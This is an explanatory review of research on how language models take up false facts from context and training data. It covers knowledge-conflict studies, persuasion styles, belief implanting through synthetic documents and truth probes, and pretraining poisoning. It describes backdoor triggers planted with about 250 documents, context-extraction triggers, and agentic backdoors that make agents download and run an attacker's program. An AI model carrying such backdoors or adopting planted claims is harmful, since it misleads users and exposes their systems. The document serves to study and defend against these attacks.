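| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
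| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

They conclude that models have a strong confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with their existing answer. The figures only partly support the word "strong". With one passage on each side, the eight models averaged 54%, where 50% would mean no preference. ChatGPT leaned slightly towards the new answer. The bias is clearer in GPT-4, on the yes-or-no questions (65% on average) and with two passages on each side (64%). Some of the added passages came from Wikipedia, though, and may have been more convincing than the generated ones.

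The difference between the first two rows is more useful for defenders. Adding one passage supporting the original answer raised GPT-4's rate from 8.9% to 50.3%, even though that passage was outnumbered two to one.

The order of the passages can matter more than any of these factors. Llama 2's smallest version kept its original answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. PaLM 2 also favoured the later passage, ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one, and order made little difference to GPT-4. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use therefore can't tell where to place a false passage.

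Kortukov and colleagues found a related effect within single documents. A model was more likely to keep its old wrong answer if that answer appeared somewhere in the text, even though the text didn't present it as correct. By the same logic, a false page would probably mislead a model more often if it never mentioned the true answer, but they tested only true documents.

### Tasks that call for context and tasks that call for memory

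In all these experiments, the model had to answer a question with the help of a passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the facts the same and changed the task. They gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a passage that agreed with the model, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one is a dance party. The tasks included copying the relevant sentence, answering from the passage alone, and disregarding the passage to answer from the model's own knowledge.

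A passage that contradicted the model's knowledge made almost no difference to copying, but it greatly lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy when the model was supposed to answer from its own knowledge. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when it contained a plausible contradiction and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Stronger instructions to disregard the passage changed the scores but not the order of the three conditions.

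The same model also made the opposite mistake. When told to go only by the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if it agreed with the model's own view. So GPT-5.2 doesn't always rely on the same source, and instructions only partly control which one it uses.

Sun and colleagues generated the implausible passages but took the plausible ones from existing datasets in which a question has two or more acceptable answers. In many of the cases behind the 33.7% figure, GPT-5.2 may therefore have moved from one acceptable answer to another, which is less alarming than giving up a known fact for a falsehood.

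They also argue that earlier findings seemed inconsistent because the tasks differed. That can't explain much of the disagreement between Longpre, Xie and Kortukov, who all set much the same task. The argument is more useful as a warning against applying these three studies' adoption rates to other uses, such as fact-checking, where the model is supposed to use its own knowledge.

### Coherence and repetition

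*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) has the clearest measurements of the effect of coherence. Its dataset, now known as ParaConflict, covers six kinds of fact: national capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. Each fact comes with no false claim, one false sentence, or a coherent false paragraph. The table shows how often three small open models gave the true answer, and how much it helped to tell them to use only their own memory.

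| Condition | Gemma (2B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 78.1% | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| One false sentence | 11.3% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| One false sentence, told to use memory | 29.6% | 55.0% | 70.1% |
| False paragraph | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| False paragraph, told to use memory | 10.5% | 19.8% | 3.7% |

The false paragraph almost eliminated correct answers. The instruction restored most of Llama 3's accuracy when the context contained one false sentence, but very little when it contained a false paragraph. These are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so a chatbot might well do better.

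*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and its most consistent finding was also the effect of coherence. Most of its prompts put a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about Poland's capital. Replacing that sentence with a coherent paragraph of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points and a range of 1 to 57.

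Length alone might produce such a rise, so Fouilhé and colleagues also put an irrelevant passage about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of research models, this passage raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. But it lowered the rate in many of the newer models, by as much as 39 percentage points. Length may explain the result in Pythia, but it can't explain why coherent paragraphs raised the rate in all 31 models.

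Repeating the false fact is an easier method. When the false capital appeared twice in the prompt instead of once, Pythia models of every size gave the false answer 85% to 97% of the time, and further copies added little. Sun and colleagues found that repeating whole passages made models rely on the context at least as much as a carefully written explanation did. The remaining errors tended towards whichever answer appeared more often.

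It's hard to see this shift as sensible weighing of evidence, because a second copy of a sentence contains no new information. The Bayesian formula would justify the shift only if the copies came from independent sources. A simpler explanation, at least for small models, is that they copy recent text. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the sentence to say that the capital of Poland is *not* London, the smallest Pythia model named London about as often as before, while the largest, with 12 billion parameters, named it 42 points less often.

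### Rare subjects and larger models

A false claim should be easier to plant when the model saw little about the subject in training. Xie and colleagues found this pattern when the prompt contained one passage supporting the model's original answer and another supporting a conflicting one. GPT-4 kept its original answer about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, compared with 62–65% overall.

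The pattern does not hold clearly in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues compared how often a country's name appears in ordinary text with how often a model resisted a false capital for it. Resistance rose clearly with frequency in 17 of the 31 models, but there was no relationship in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even obscure capitals firmly, although their word counts may also be a poor match for Qwen3's training data. If the first explanation is right, an attacker targeting large models would have to pick subjects much more obscure than a small country.

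Larger models generally kept the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and this tendency across the six kinds of fact. This is partly because some smaller models had no memorised answer to keep. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models got every author wrong in the book questions even without a false claim, so when they repeated the false author, the context hadn't overridden a correct answer. This is why the standard experiment begins with the question alone, without any context.

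Post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant) also changes how often models give memorised answers, and the direction of the change varies by model family. Fouilhé and colleagues report that it lowered the rate by about 13 points in Qwen3. In Mistral's Ministral family, the instruction-tuned versions gave memorised answers about 21 points more often than the base models, and the reasoning versions 5 points less often.

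### How the claim and the question are worded

Users also put false claims into the context. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, invented a false alternative to each and expressed it in 19 styles, including plain assertion, appeal to authority, hearsay, sarcasm and the tone people use with small children. After each statement they asked two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They counted a model as adopting the claim only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second. They analysed 16 open models, using only the facts that each model got right beforehand.

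Six styles ranked as significantly more persuasive than chance across the models:

- a child-directed tone ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")
- a command to remember the claim
- formal language
- an appeal to an authority
- an invitation to suppose that the claim is true
- an emotional appeal

Four ranked as significantly less persuasive: counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, hedged statements and questions.

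A competent reader would do much of this too. A brother's belief that London is the capital of France is poor evidence that it is, and a user who says "suppose" presumably wants answers within the supposition. The effect of the child-directed tone is harder to justify. The test compares average ranks, so it shows which styles work most consistently but not how many more answers they change.

Like Fouilhé and colleagues, Du and colleagues found that larger models are harder to persuade, at least in the Llama and Gemma families. Qwen3's instruction-tuned models were easy to persuade at every size. Instruction tuning generally reduced adoption of false claims, but the tuned Qwen3-8B adopted the false claim 18 points more often than the base model. This matches Fouilhé and colleagues' result for the same family, so it is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

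The wording of the question can have an even larger effect. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when a standard question followed the false sentence. When the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it did so 95% of the time. The largest swing reported in the abstract is 80 points, but the detailed results reach 95. Testing with only one of these prompts would make the model look either completely susceptible to false facts or nearly immune to them.

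All the models in that study received raw text, without the formatting that chat models normally get, so its exact figures may not apply to chatbots. But the size of the swing is a reason to distrust any adoption rate measured with a single template. It also means an attacker can't count on a high adoption rate, since other people usually write the question.

### Attention heads that change roles

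Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed that some attention heads promote information from the model's memory and others promote information from the context. If these roles are separate, developers could switch off whichever heads they trust less.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma by removing one head at a time and measuring how the probability of each answer changed. They ranked the heads by how much removal raised the probability of the false capital after a single false sentence. For two of the top four heads, removal lowered that probability when the false claim came in a coherent paragraph. Removing one of these heads raised the probability by 0.13 after the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph. So a head's role depends on the text, even for the most influential heads.

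Removing several heads at once also gave disappointing results. With a false paragraph in the context, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

Li and colleagues explain how one head could do both jobs with a small theoretical model. It has two layers and learns two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and copying the word that followed an earlier mention of the same phrase. Four numbers describe the second layer. C₁ is how strongly it attends to the word it could copy, and C₂ is how strongly it attends to the subject. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it then outputs the copied word and the remembered fact. When a prompt invites both, the model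 gives the remembered fact if

exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

and otherwise copies from the context. The attention strengths sit inside exponentials, so a modest change in either can reverse the outcome. That would fit the large swings from small changes in wording, although a two-layer model with one head per layer is a long way from a real one.

They also devised an intervention that runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few selected heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs back in. With a false paragraph in the context, this raised Gemma's accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4% and Llama 2's from 0.2% to 83.0%, so the true answer was evidently still accessible. The method is seriously limited as a defence because someone must decide beforehand whether to favour memory or context, and in the cases that matter nobody knows which is right.

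### How the choice of judge changes the result

Most of the studies above use multiple-choice questions or check for a particular word, so they don't need a judge model. When a model writes freely, another model usually grades the output, and that model may have a knowledge conflict of its own.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models small sets of structured data about Czech and Slovak topics and asked them to put the information into sentences. Some sets were true, some had names or dates replaced with other real ones, and some had them replaced with invented ones. A judge scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data, whether or not the data was true. If models resist false input, they should score lower on the false sets.

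With Kimi K3 as the judge, scores for false data were 0.049 points lower than scores for true data. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judging the same texts, the gap was 0.177 points, about 3.6 times as large. Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi more because it agreed better with human graders. On texts not used to tune the judges' instructions, Kimi's weighted kappa (an agreement score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.711, and DeepSeek's was 0.350.

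Even 0.049 may overstate the drop. On the texts that people also graded, Kimi's scores were higher than the human graders' by 0.35 points for true data but only 0.16 for false data. If that difference held for the whole dataset, the judge's bias would more than account for the drop.

The models therefore put false data into sentences almost as faithfully as true data, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that contradictions barely affect copying. In one exception, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the real date. It also rejected 1848 as the year of an album because the singer had not yet been born. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative changed the average score by only 0.012 points.

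Sun and colleagues saw the same bias in GPT-4o as a judge. One test passage recommended treating a toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The expected answer to whether you can treat a toothache at home was yes. A model repeated the passage's advice, including the statement that most toothaches need no dentist. GPT-4o marked this answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it was supposed to check only whether the answer matched the expected one. In a poisoning experiment, a judge like this could undercount successful attacks by marking down answers that repeat the planted claim.

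### When following the context is right

A high adoption rate here is less worrying than it looks, because Xie and colleagues had instructed the models to answer from the passage they were given. A model that chose Néma, in Mauritania, as the capital of France was following that instruction.

Retrieval is also meant to get models to adopt claims from the context. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. A model trained before the 2026 final will have learned that Argentina are the champions, and a document reporting Spain's win over Argentina contradicts that. The model should accept the document, but it can't tell from its training alone that the report is true, since a hoax would look much the same to it. The same holds for a company's internal rules, yesterday's prices and anything else that was never in the training data.

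A little arithmetic shows how the same habit can be good in general and bad under attack. Let p be the share of conflicts in which the document is right, let a be the adoption rate, and assume that the model is right whenever the document is wrong. If the model adopts true and false documents equally often, its accuracy on conflicting questions is

a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

Suppose the document is right in nine out of ten conflicts with the model's own answer. A model that adopts the document's answer 95% of the time is then right in 86% of conflicts, while one that adopts it 5% of the time is right in only 14%. But on a question where an attacker controls the only document, the document is always wrong, and the first model's accuracy falls to 5%.

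Because an adoption rate isn't a failure rate, a more informative measure would be the difference between how often a model adopts true documents and how often it adopts false ones, with the same model and comparable questions. The published figures don't allow that comparison across studies. Kortukov et al. and Xie et al. both tested Llama 2, but the true documents and the false passages came with different questions. GPT-5.2's much better resistance to implausible passages suggests that models can tell true documents from false ones to some extent. But it seems to have relied on plausibility, and an attacker can choose a false claim that is plausible.

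## Does the model believe the false fact or only repeat it?

A model that reads the travel article and answers "Sydney" may have changed its picture of Australia, or it may only be going along with the text in front of it. A single answer can't distinguish the two, but the model's behaviour on other questions can. Researchers therefore define belief by what a model does and what its activations look like, without claiming that it believes things as people do. They use three tests:

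- Does the model defend the claim when someone challenges it, for example with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree"?
- Does it reason from the claim when answering other questions? Asked how long it takes to get from the Opera House to the national parliament, a model that reasons from the false capital describes a short trip across town instead of a three-hour drive.
- Does a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, score the claim as true?

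A model can pass one test and fail another, and false claims in the context often produce such mixed results.

### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with simple statements that they know to be true or false. They run each one through the model and record the activations at its last token in one chosen layer, which gives a list of several thousand numbers, h. They then fit a logistic regression, which finds weights w and a constant b such that

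p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. After checking that the probe also works on other sets of statements, they apply it to the claim they care about. The probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a model can answer "Sydney" while the probe scores that answer as false.

How well a probe separates true statements from false ones depends heavily on the layer. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on 800 true and 800 false statements in plain text and tested it on statements in chat format. At layer 56, the probe scored a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time. At layers 24 to 30, it did no better than chance.

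### Prompts, direct edits and synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) make the fullest comparison in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in the same Llama model. The facts fall into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
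| Event before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the training cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Each fact came with several paragraphs of invented background, and the researchers tried three ways of implanting it:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts (an application's standing instructions), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
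- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changes selected weights so that a subject leads to a new object. For example, it links the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** The model trained on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test reasoning, they gave the models tasks that depend on the false fact without asking about it. For the cake fact, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial kitchen and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the models to use the false fact in such tasks, not just repeat it, though egregious facts had less effect on practical work such as writing code. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce this effect. Prompted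 models also followed the false fact about as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

The researchers also tested whether models would keep the false claim under pressure. They told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, or had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. One first said that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When told that a model with false beliefs had written this answer, it correctly said that voters had rejected the amendment, with 59% against. Models trained with synthetic document fine-tuning kept most of the false facts under all three kinds of pressure, though they gave up some egregious ones.

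Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not change the model's underlying belief. The result fits that conclusion, but it also fits a model that accepted the claim and then had good reason to drop it. If one text is the only support for a claim and someone credible says the text is wrong, giving up the claim is reasonable, as people do with newspaper reports they had sincerely believed. The defence test therefore can't fully distinguish a claim the model never accepted from one it accepted on weak evidence.

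In a further control, the model was told to *pretend* that the false account was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when it also had to scrutinise its answers. The fine-tuned models did not show this drop, which is good evidence that they weren't just pretending. Prompted models did show it, so their behaviour is at least consistent with pretence.

### Two probes with different answers

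For each fact, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. They counted the truth probe as wrong only if it scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Synthetic documents usually produced this error and, surprisingly, so did prompting, except on the most egregious facts. The instruction to scrutinise beliefs lowered the probe's score for prompted facts much more than for fine-tuned ones.

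Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter, "adversarial" probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and also used 20 topics they had left alone. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics, with the correct answers marked, and tested it on the remaining one. An ordinary probe learns to tell true from false statements of general knowledge, but this one can use any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements.

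It detected most of the false facts. The ones it missed all came from synthetic documents: every event after the training cutoff and three of the five before it.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons from the claim | usually | rarely | usually |
| Keeps it under pressure | often not | rarely | usually, except some egregious facts |
| Ordinary probe scores it as true | usually | rarely | usually |
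| Escapes the adversarial probe | no | no | only the most plausible facts |

Only the adversarial probe supports the statement in the paper's introduction that prompted claims have internal representations distinct from those of genuine knowledge. Even then, a detectable difference doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claims. When the researchers examined what such a probe relied on, they found features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also features for how normal or unsurprising something is. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have been detecting their style.

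### The role of plausibility

Egregious facts did worst on almost every test. Among the fine-tuned models, the best predictor of success was the probability the unedited model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question. This probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts (r²) on most of the belief measures. The model's rating of a fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

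A model's belief in an implausible fact can also depend on the task. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A tester who tried only one of these tasks would get the wrong impression.

Results for events after the training cutoff are harder to interpret. The researchers chose surprising real events, and the false version was typically that they had not happened, so the unedited model often favoured the false version already. A high score on these events may therefore have little to do with the implanting.

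### Following a fact and naming its source

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use a stricter definition of belief. They put one false fact inside a tag in the system prompt, and count the model as believing it only if the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source in its reasoning or answer. On simple questions, the open model Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time. When it went along with a fact, it nearly always added something like "the provided facts state that".

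Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that converts intermediate activations into the words they point towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original Qwen, a false fact in the tag raised this measure well above its normal level. The original model seldom asserted these facts itself, so the main measurement comes from text that another version of the model had written, but the result was much the same when the model was only processing the prompt.

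This seems to conflict with the results from the ordinary truth probe, which scored most prompted facts as true. But this study presented each claim in a single bare sentence, while the earlier study used the most persuasive of 20 prompts. The models and measurement methods also differ, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Training can change the result. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen on synthetic documents about many false facts, each with its own fact in the tag, and then tested it on new facts. The share of answers that met their standard rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, and the lens no longer showed signs of rejection. But the model still gave up claims under repeated push-back more often than one fine-tuned on a single fact. After similar training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without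 mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time.

They also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate further, but training a model on any measure of belief makes that measure less trustworthy, and they warn that the model may have learned to hide the source without changing what it believes.

### Historical personas

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that plays a historical character also comes to represent that character's mistakes as true. They used the 15 personas they had already induced with biographical facts, and compared two kinds of false statement. "Era-believed" statements are ones the person would probably have accepted, such as the view among Darwin's contemporaries that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. "Era-false" statements cover the same topics, but the person would have rejected them. Each persona had 120 statements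 of each kind.

The comparison controls for a simple problem. A persona might raise or lower the probe's scores for all falsehoods, perhaps only because the prompt is longer or stranger. The researchers therefore measured how much each kind of statement's score changed when the model took on the persona, and subtracted one change from the other:

protection gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

Llama's average gap was +0.86 with system prompts and +0.46 with 32 biographical facts in the context. With system prompts, the gap was positive for all 15 personas. Neutral facts and facts from other personas did not reproduce the effect. The gap may be smaller with biographical facts partly because the model never took on some obscure personas.

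A positive gap does not show that the model has started to believe the era-believed statements, only that their scores fell less, or rose more, than those of the matched falsehoods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores below zero count as false and both kinds of statement start at −3.00. Under the persona, the era-believed statements fall to −3.64 and the matched falsehoods to −4.50. The gap is −0.64 − (−1.50) = +0.86, although both kinds now score as more false. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the persona lowered the scores of era-believed statements less, but the absolute scores of these statements stayed close to those of the matched falsehoods and did not move into the true region.

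The size of the gap can also be misleading. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in each character's voice produced the largest gap, +0.93. The researchers then rescaled the probe so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. On that scale, fine-tuning raised era-believed statements by only 0.05, to 0.43. They must have started at about 0.38, presumably because old scientific errors sound fairly plausible. Era-true statements, which are true today and which the character would also have accepted, scored 0.86.

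The challenge test gave a similar result to the probe. The researchers attributed to the model a claim that people believed in the persona's era, then replied that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned personas defended the claim 14.2% of the time, and personas created with system prompts or in-context facts defended it less often. The model often withdrew the claim without dropping the persona.

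### The larger shift after harmful training

Fine-tuning on harmful data had a much larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment, and compared them with the persona models. They also tested Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains a model on a written description of a character and on that character's reflections on itself.

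| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score (0 = false, 1 = true) | Defends the claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe scores rose most for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, although the training data was about medicine. The +0.28 is for these statements, while the two behavioural rates cover 13 categories. The figure for Open Character Training is less certain because the paper describes it once as a rise and elsewhere as a difference between era-believed and era-false statements.

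A rise of 0.28 is about a quarter of the distance from the average false statement to the average true one. The statements also differ between rows, since the persona models were tested on errors such as the aether and the misaligned model was tested on harmful claims. But the amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because harmful advice still produced the larger shift when the researchers trained character models with the same recipe and number of examples.

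These experiments introduced the harmful advice only through fine-tuning. Eight reckless answers in the context made Gemini give bad advice on unrelated subjects, but the experiments do not show whether such answers also change what the model represents as true.

### Problems with the tests

A truth probe may detect coherence or likelihood instead of belief, because true statements tend to be more coherent and more likely to appear in ordinary text than false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this. They also checked whether their probe was only detecting what the persona would say. The direction separating era-believed from era-false statements was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), which rules out that explanation but not the other two.

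For the fine-tuned personas, the model was more likely to defend a statement when challenged if the statement had a higher probe score. It defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one above. But the correlation was only 0.21, so a probe score is a poor guide to whether the model will defend any particular claim.

Role-play also differs from accepting what a document says. When a system prompt tells a model to be Darwin, repeating Darwin's errors is part of playing the role well. The false article about Sydney contains no instructions. The persona results are therefore weak evidence about how models treat false documents. The persuasive prompts that Slocum and colleagues used are more like false documents, but they were still part of the standing instructions, which a model has more reason to trust than a page from a stranger.

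Their fine-tuning experiments suggest that the distinction also matters inside the model. Labelling every training document as false barely weakened the model's belief in the more plausible facts. When they instead trained the model on chats in which it was told to pretend, it did not believe the facts afterwards. They suspect that the model associated the false material with a role and kept it separate from its normal answers.

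The person who asked about Australia gets a wrong answer whether the model believes the false fact or only repeats it, but a model that only repeats it may give the right answer when challenged. A model that names its source also gives the user something to check. A retraction is still weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, because models can retract correct answers too. Under a mild challenge, the fine-tuned personas defended only 64.9% of era-true statements and abandoned the rest.

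Challenging a model can only bring back an answer it learned in training. If a planted page invents a company's refund policy or an event from last week, the model may have no competing belief to return to. Sutradhar and Roger found that their trained models tended to name the prompt as the source of facts dated after the training cutoff, so the user can see where the claim came from but not whether it is true.

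## How poisoning the context differs from poisoning the training data

Training-time poisoning means placing false, biased or trigger-bearing material in the data for fine-tuning or for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, which uses mostly text from the web. Few attackers can fine-tune someone else's model, but many can publish text that a developer may later collect. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned on synthetic documents kept false claims that it often gave up when they came only from a prompt.

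| | Poisoned context | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A page, file, tool result or example that an application will read | Text that a developer will collect and train on |
| Persistence | Until the text leaves the context window, unless software stores it | In every copy of the model, unless further training removes it |
| Users affected | Those whose context contains the text | Potentially everyone who uses the model |
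| Visibility | Anyone who can read the whole prompt can find it | A few hundred documents among many millions |
| Adding clean data | Usually weakens the poison | Can weaken it, strengthen it or make no difference |
| Removal | Delete the text | Train further, with mixed results |

### Access, reach and visibility

The same web page can be used for both kinds of attack, because a search tool may fetch it for a user and a crawler may also collect it to train a future model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of a training set one attacker could poison through Wikipedia alone. Earlier work found that well-timed edits could get into the copies of Wikipedia that developers download, and could affect at least 6.5% of the English version. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so the attacker could poison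 up to about 0.27% of that data.

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of roughly $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images. It also cites an attack on retrieval that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question. Retrieval is the easier target for an attacker who cares about one question.

Attackers also get feedback sooner when they poison the context. They can try a poisoned page on a live application, see whether the answer changes, and revise the page. Someone who poisons pre-training data has to publish the text, hope that it passes the developer's filters, and wait for the model to be released.

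A successful attack on the training data can reach far more people than one on the context. A trigger limits the effect to inputs that contain it, but one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks has no trigger and would affect anyone who asked the model to compare certain products. The difference is smaller when the poisoned context belongs to a popular application, since tampered few-shot examples affect all of that application's users.

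An application developer can log everything in the context window and search it for poisoned text. To find poisoned training data, a model developer would have to search the training set, which people who only download the model usually don't have.

### How many documents a trigger needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

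The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means the text is noticeably damaged. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution in a comparison across sizes. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of data, and the attack was about as effective. They found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and planted a trigger that switches its output from English to German.

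The next table compares the dose in the 13-billion-parameter model with the dose in a prompt where half of the examples are poisoned. The poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000, and

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

| | Training data of the 13B model | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items | 250 documents | 4 examples |
| Total | about 260 billion tokens | 8 examples |
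| Poisoned share | 0.00016% | 50% |
| Poisoned share of the texts with the trigger | 100% | 100% |

The poisoned share is about 300,000 times larger in the prompt than in the training data, but the number of poisoned items is about 60 times larger in the training data. The comparison of shares is rough because one counts tokens and the other counts examples, and a prompt with long instructions would have a lower share of poisoned tokens. The bottom row may matter more than either ratio. If the trigger never appears in clean text, everything the model reads about it comes from the attacker, however much other text there is.

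### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues did not put their pre-trained models through post-training, so their main result doesn't show that 250 poisoned documents would affect a finished chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested whether the effects of poisoning last through post-training, using much more poisoned data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They wrote the poisoned text as conversations between a user and an assistant, in formats that differed from the one the final model would use. For post-training, they fine-tuned the models on good answers and then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

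| Attacker's goal | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: write gibberish | yes | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
| Context extraction: repeat the prompt, including private text | yes | Survived, and leaked more than a handcrafted prompt did in the larger models |
| Belief manipulation: prefer one product, or state a false comparison | no | Survived, as a consistent bias towards the planted answer |
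| Jailbreaking: comply with harmful requests | yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The failure of jailbreaking isn't evidence that safety training works, because the poisoned models couldn't answer harmful requests coherently even before that training. Souly and colleagues later planted a similar trigger by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, which could already hold a conversation, and the trigger worked.

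Zhang and colleagues also tested denial of service with less poison. The effect was clear at 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold falls between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents). The two studies are therefore compatible on how much poison this behaviour needs, although Zhang and colleagues report it as a share of the training data and Souly and colleagues as a number of documents.

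Other behaviours need much more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a trigger that makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents. This post-training ended with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

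The largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so 92.7% is compatible with a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. That rate may be enough for an attacker, since an agent in regular use would encounter the path many times.

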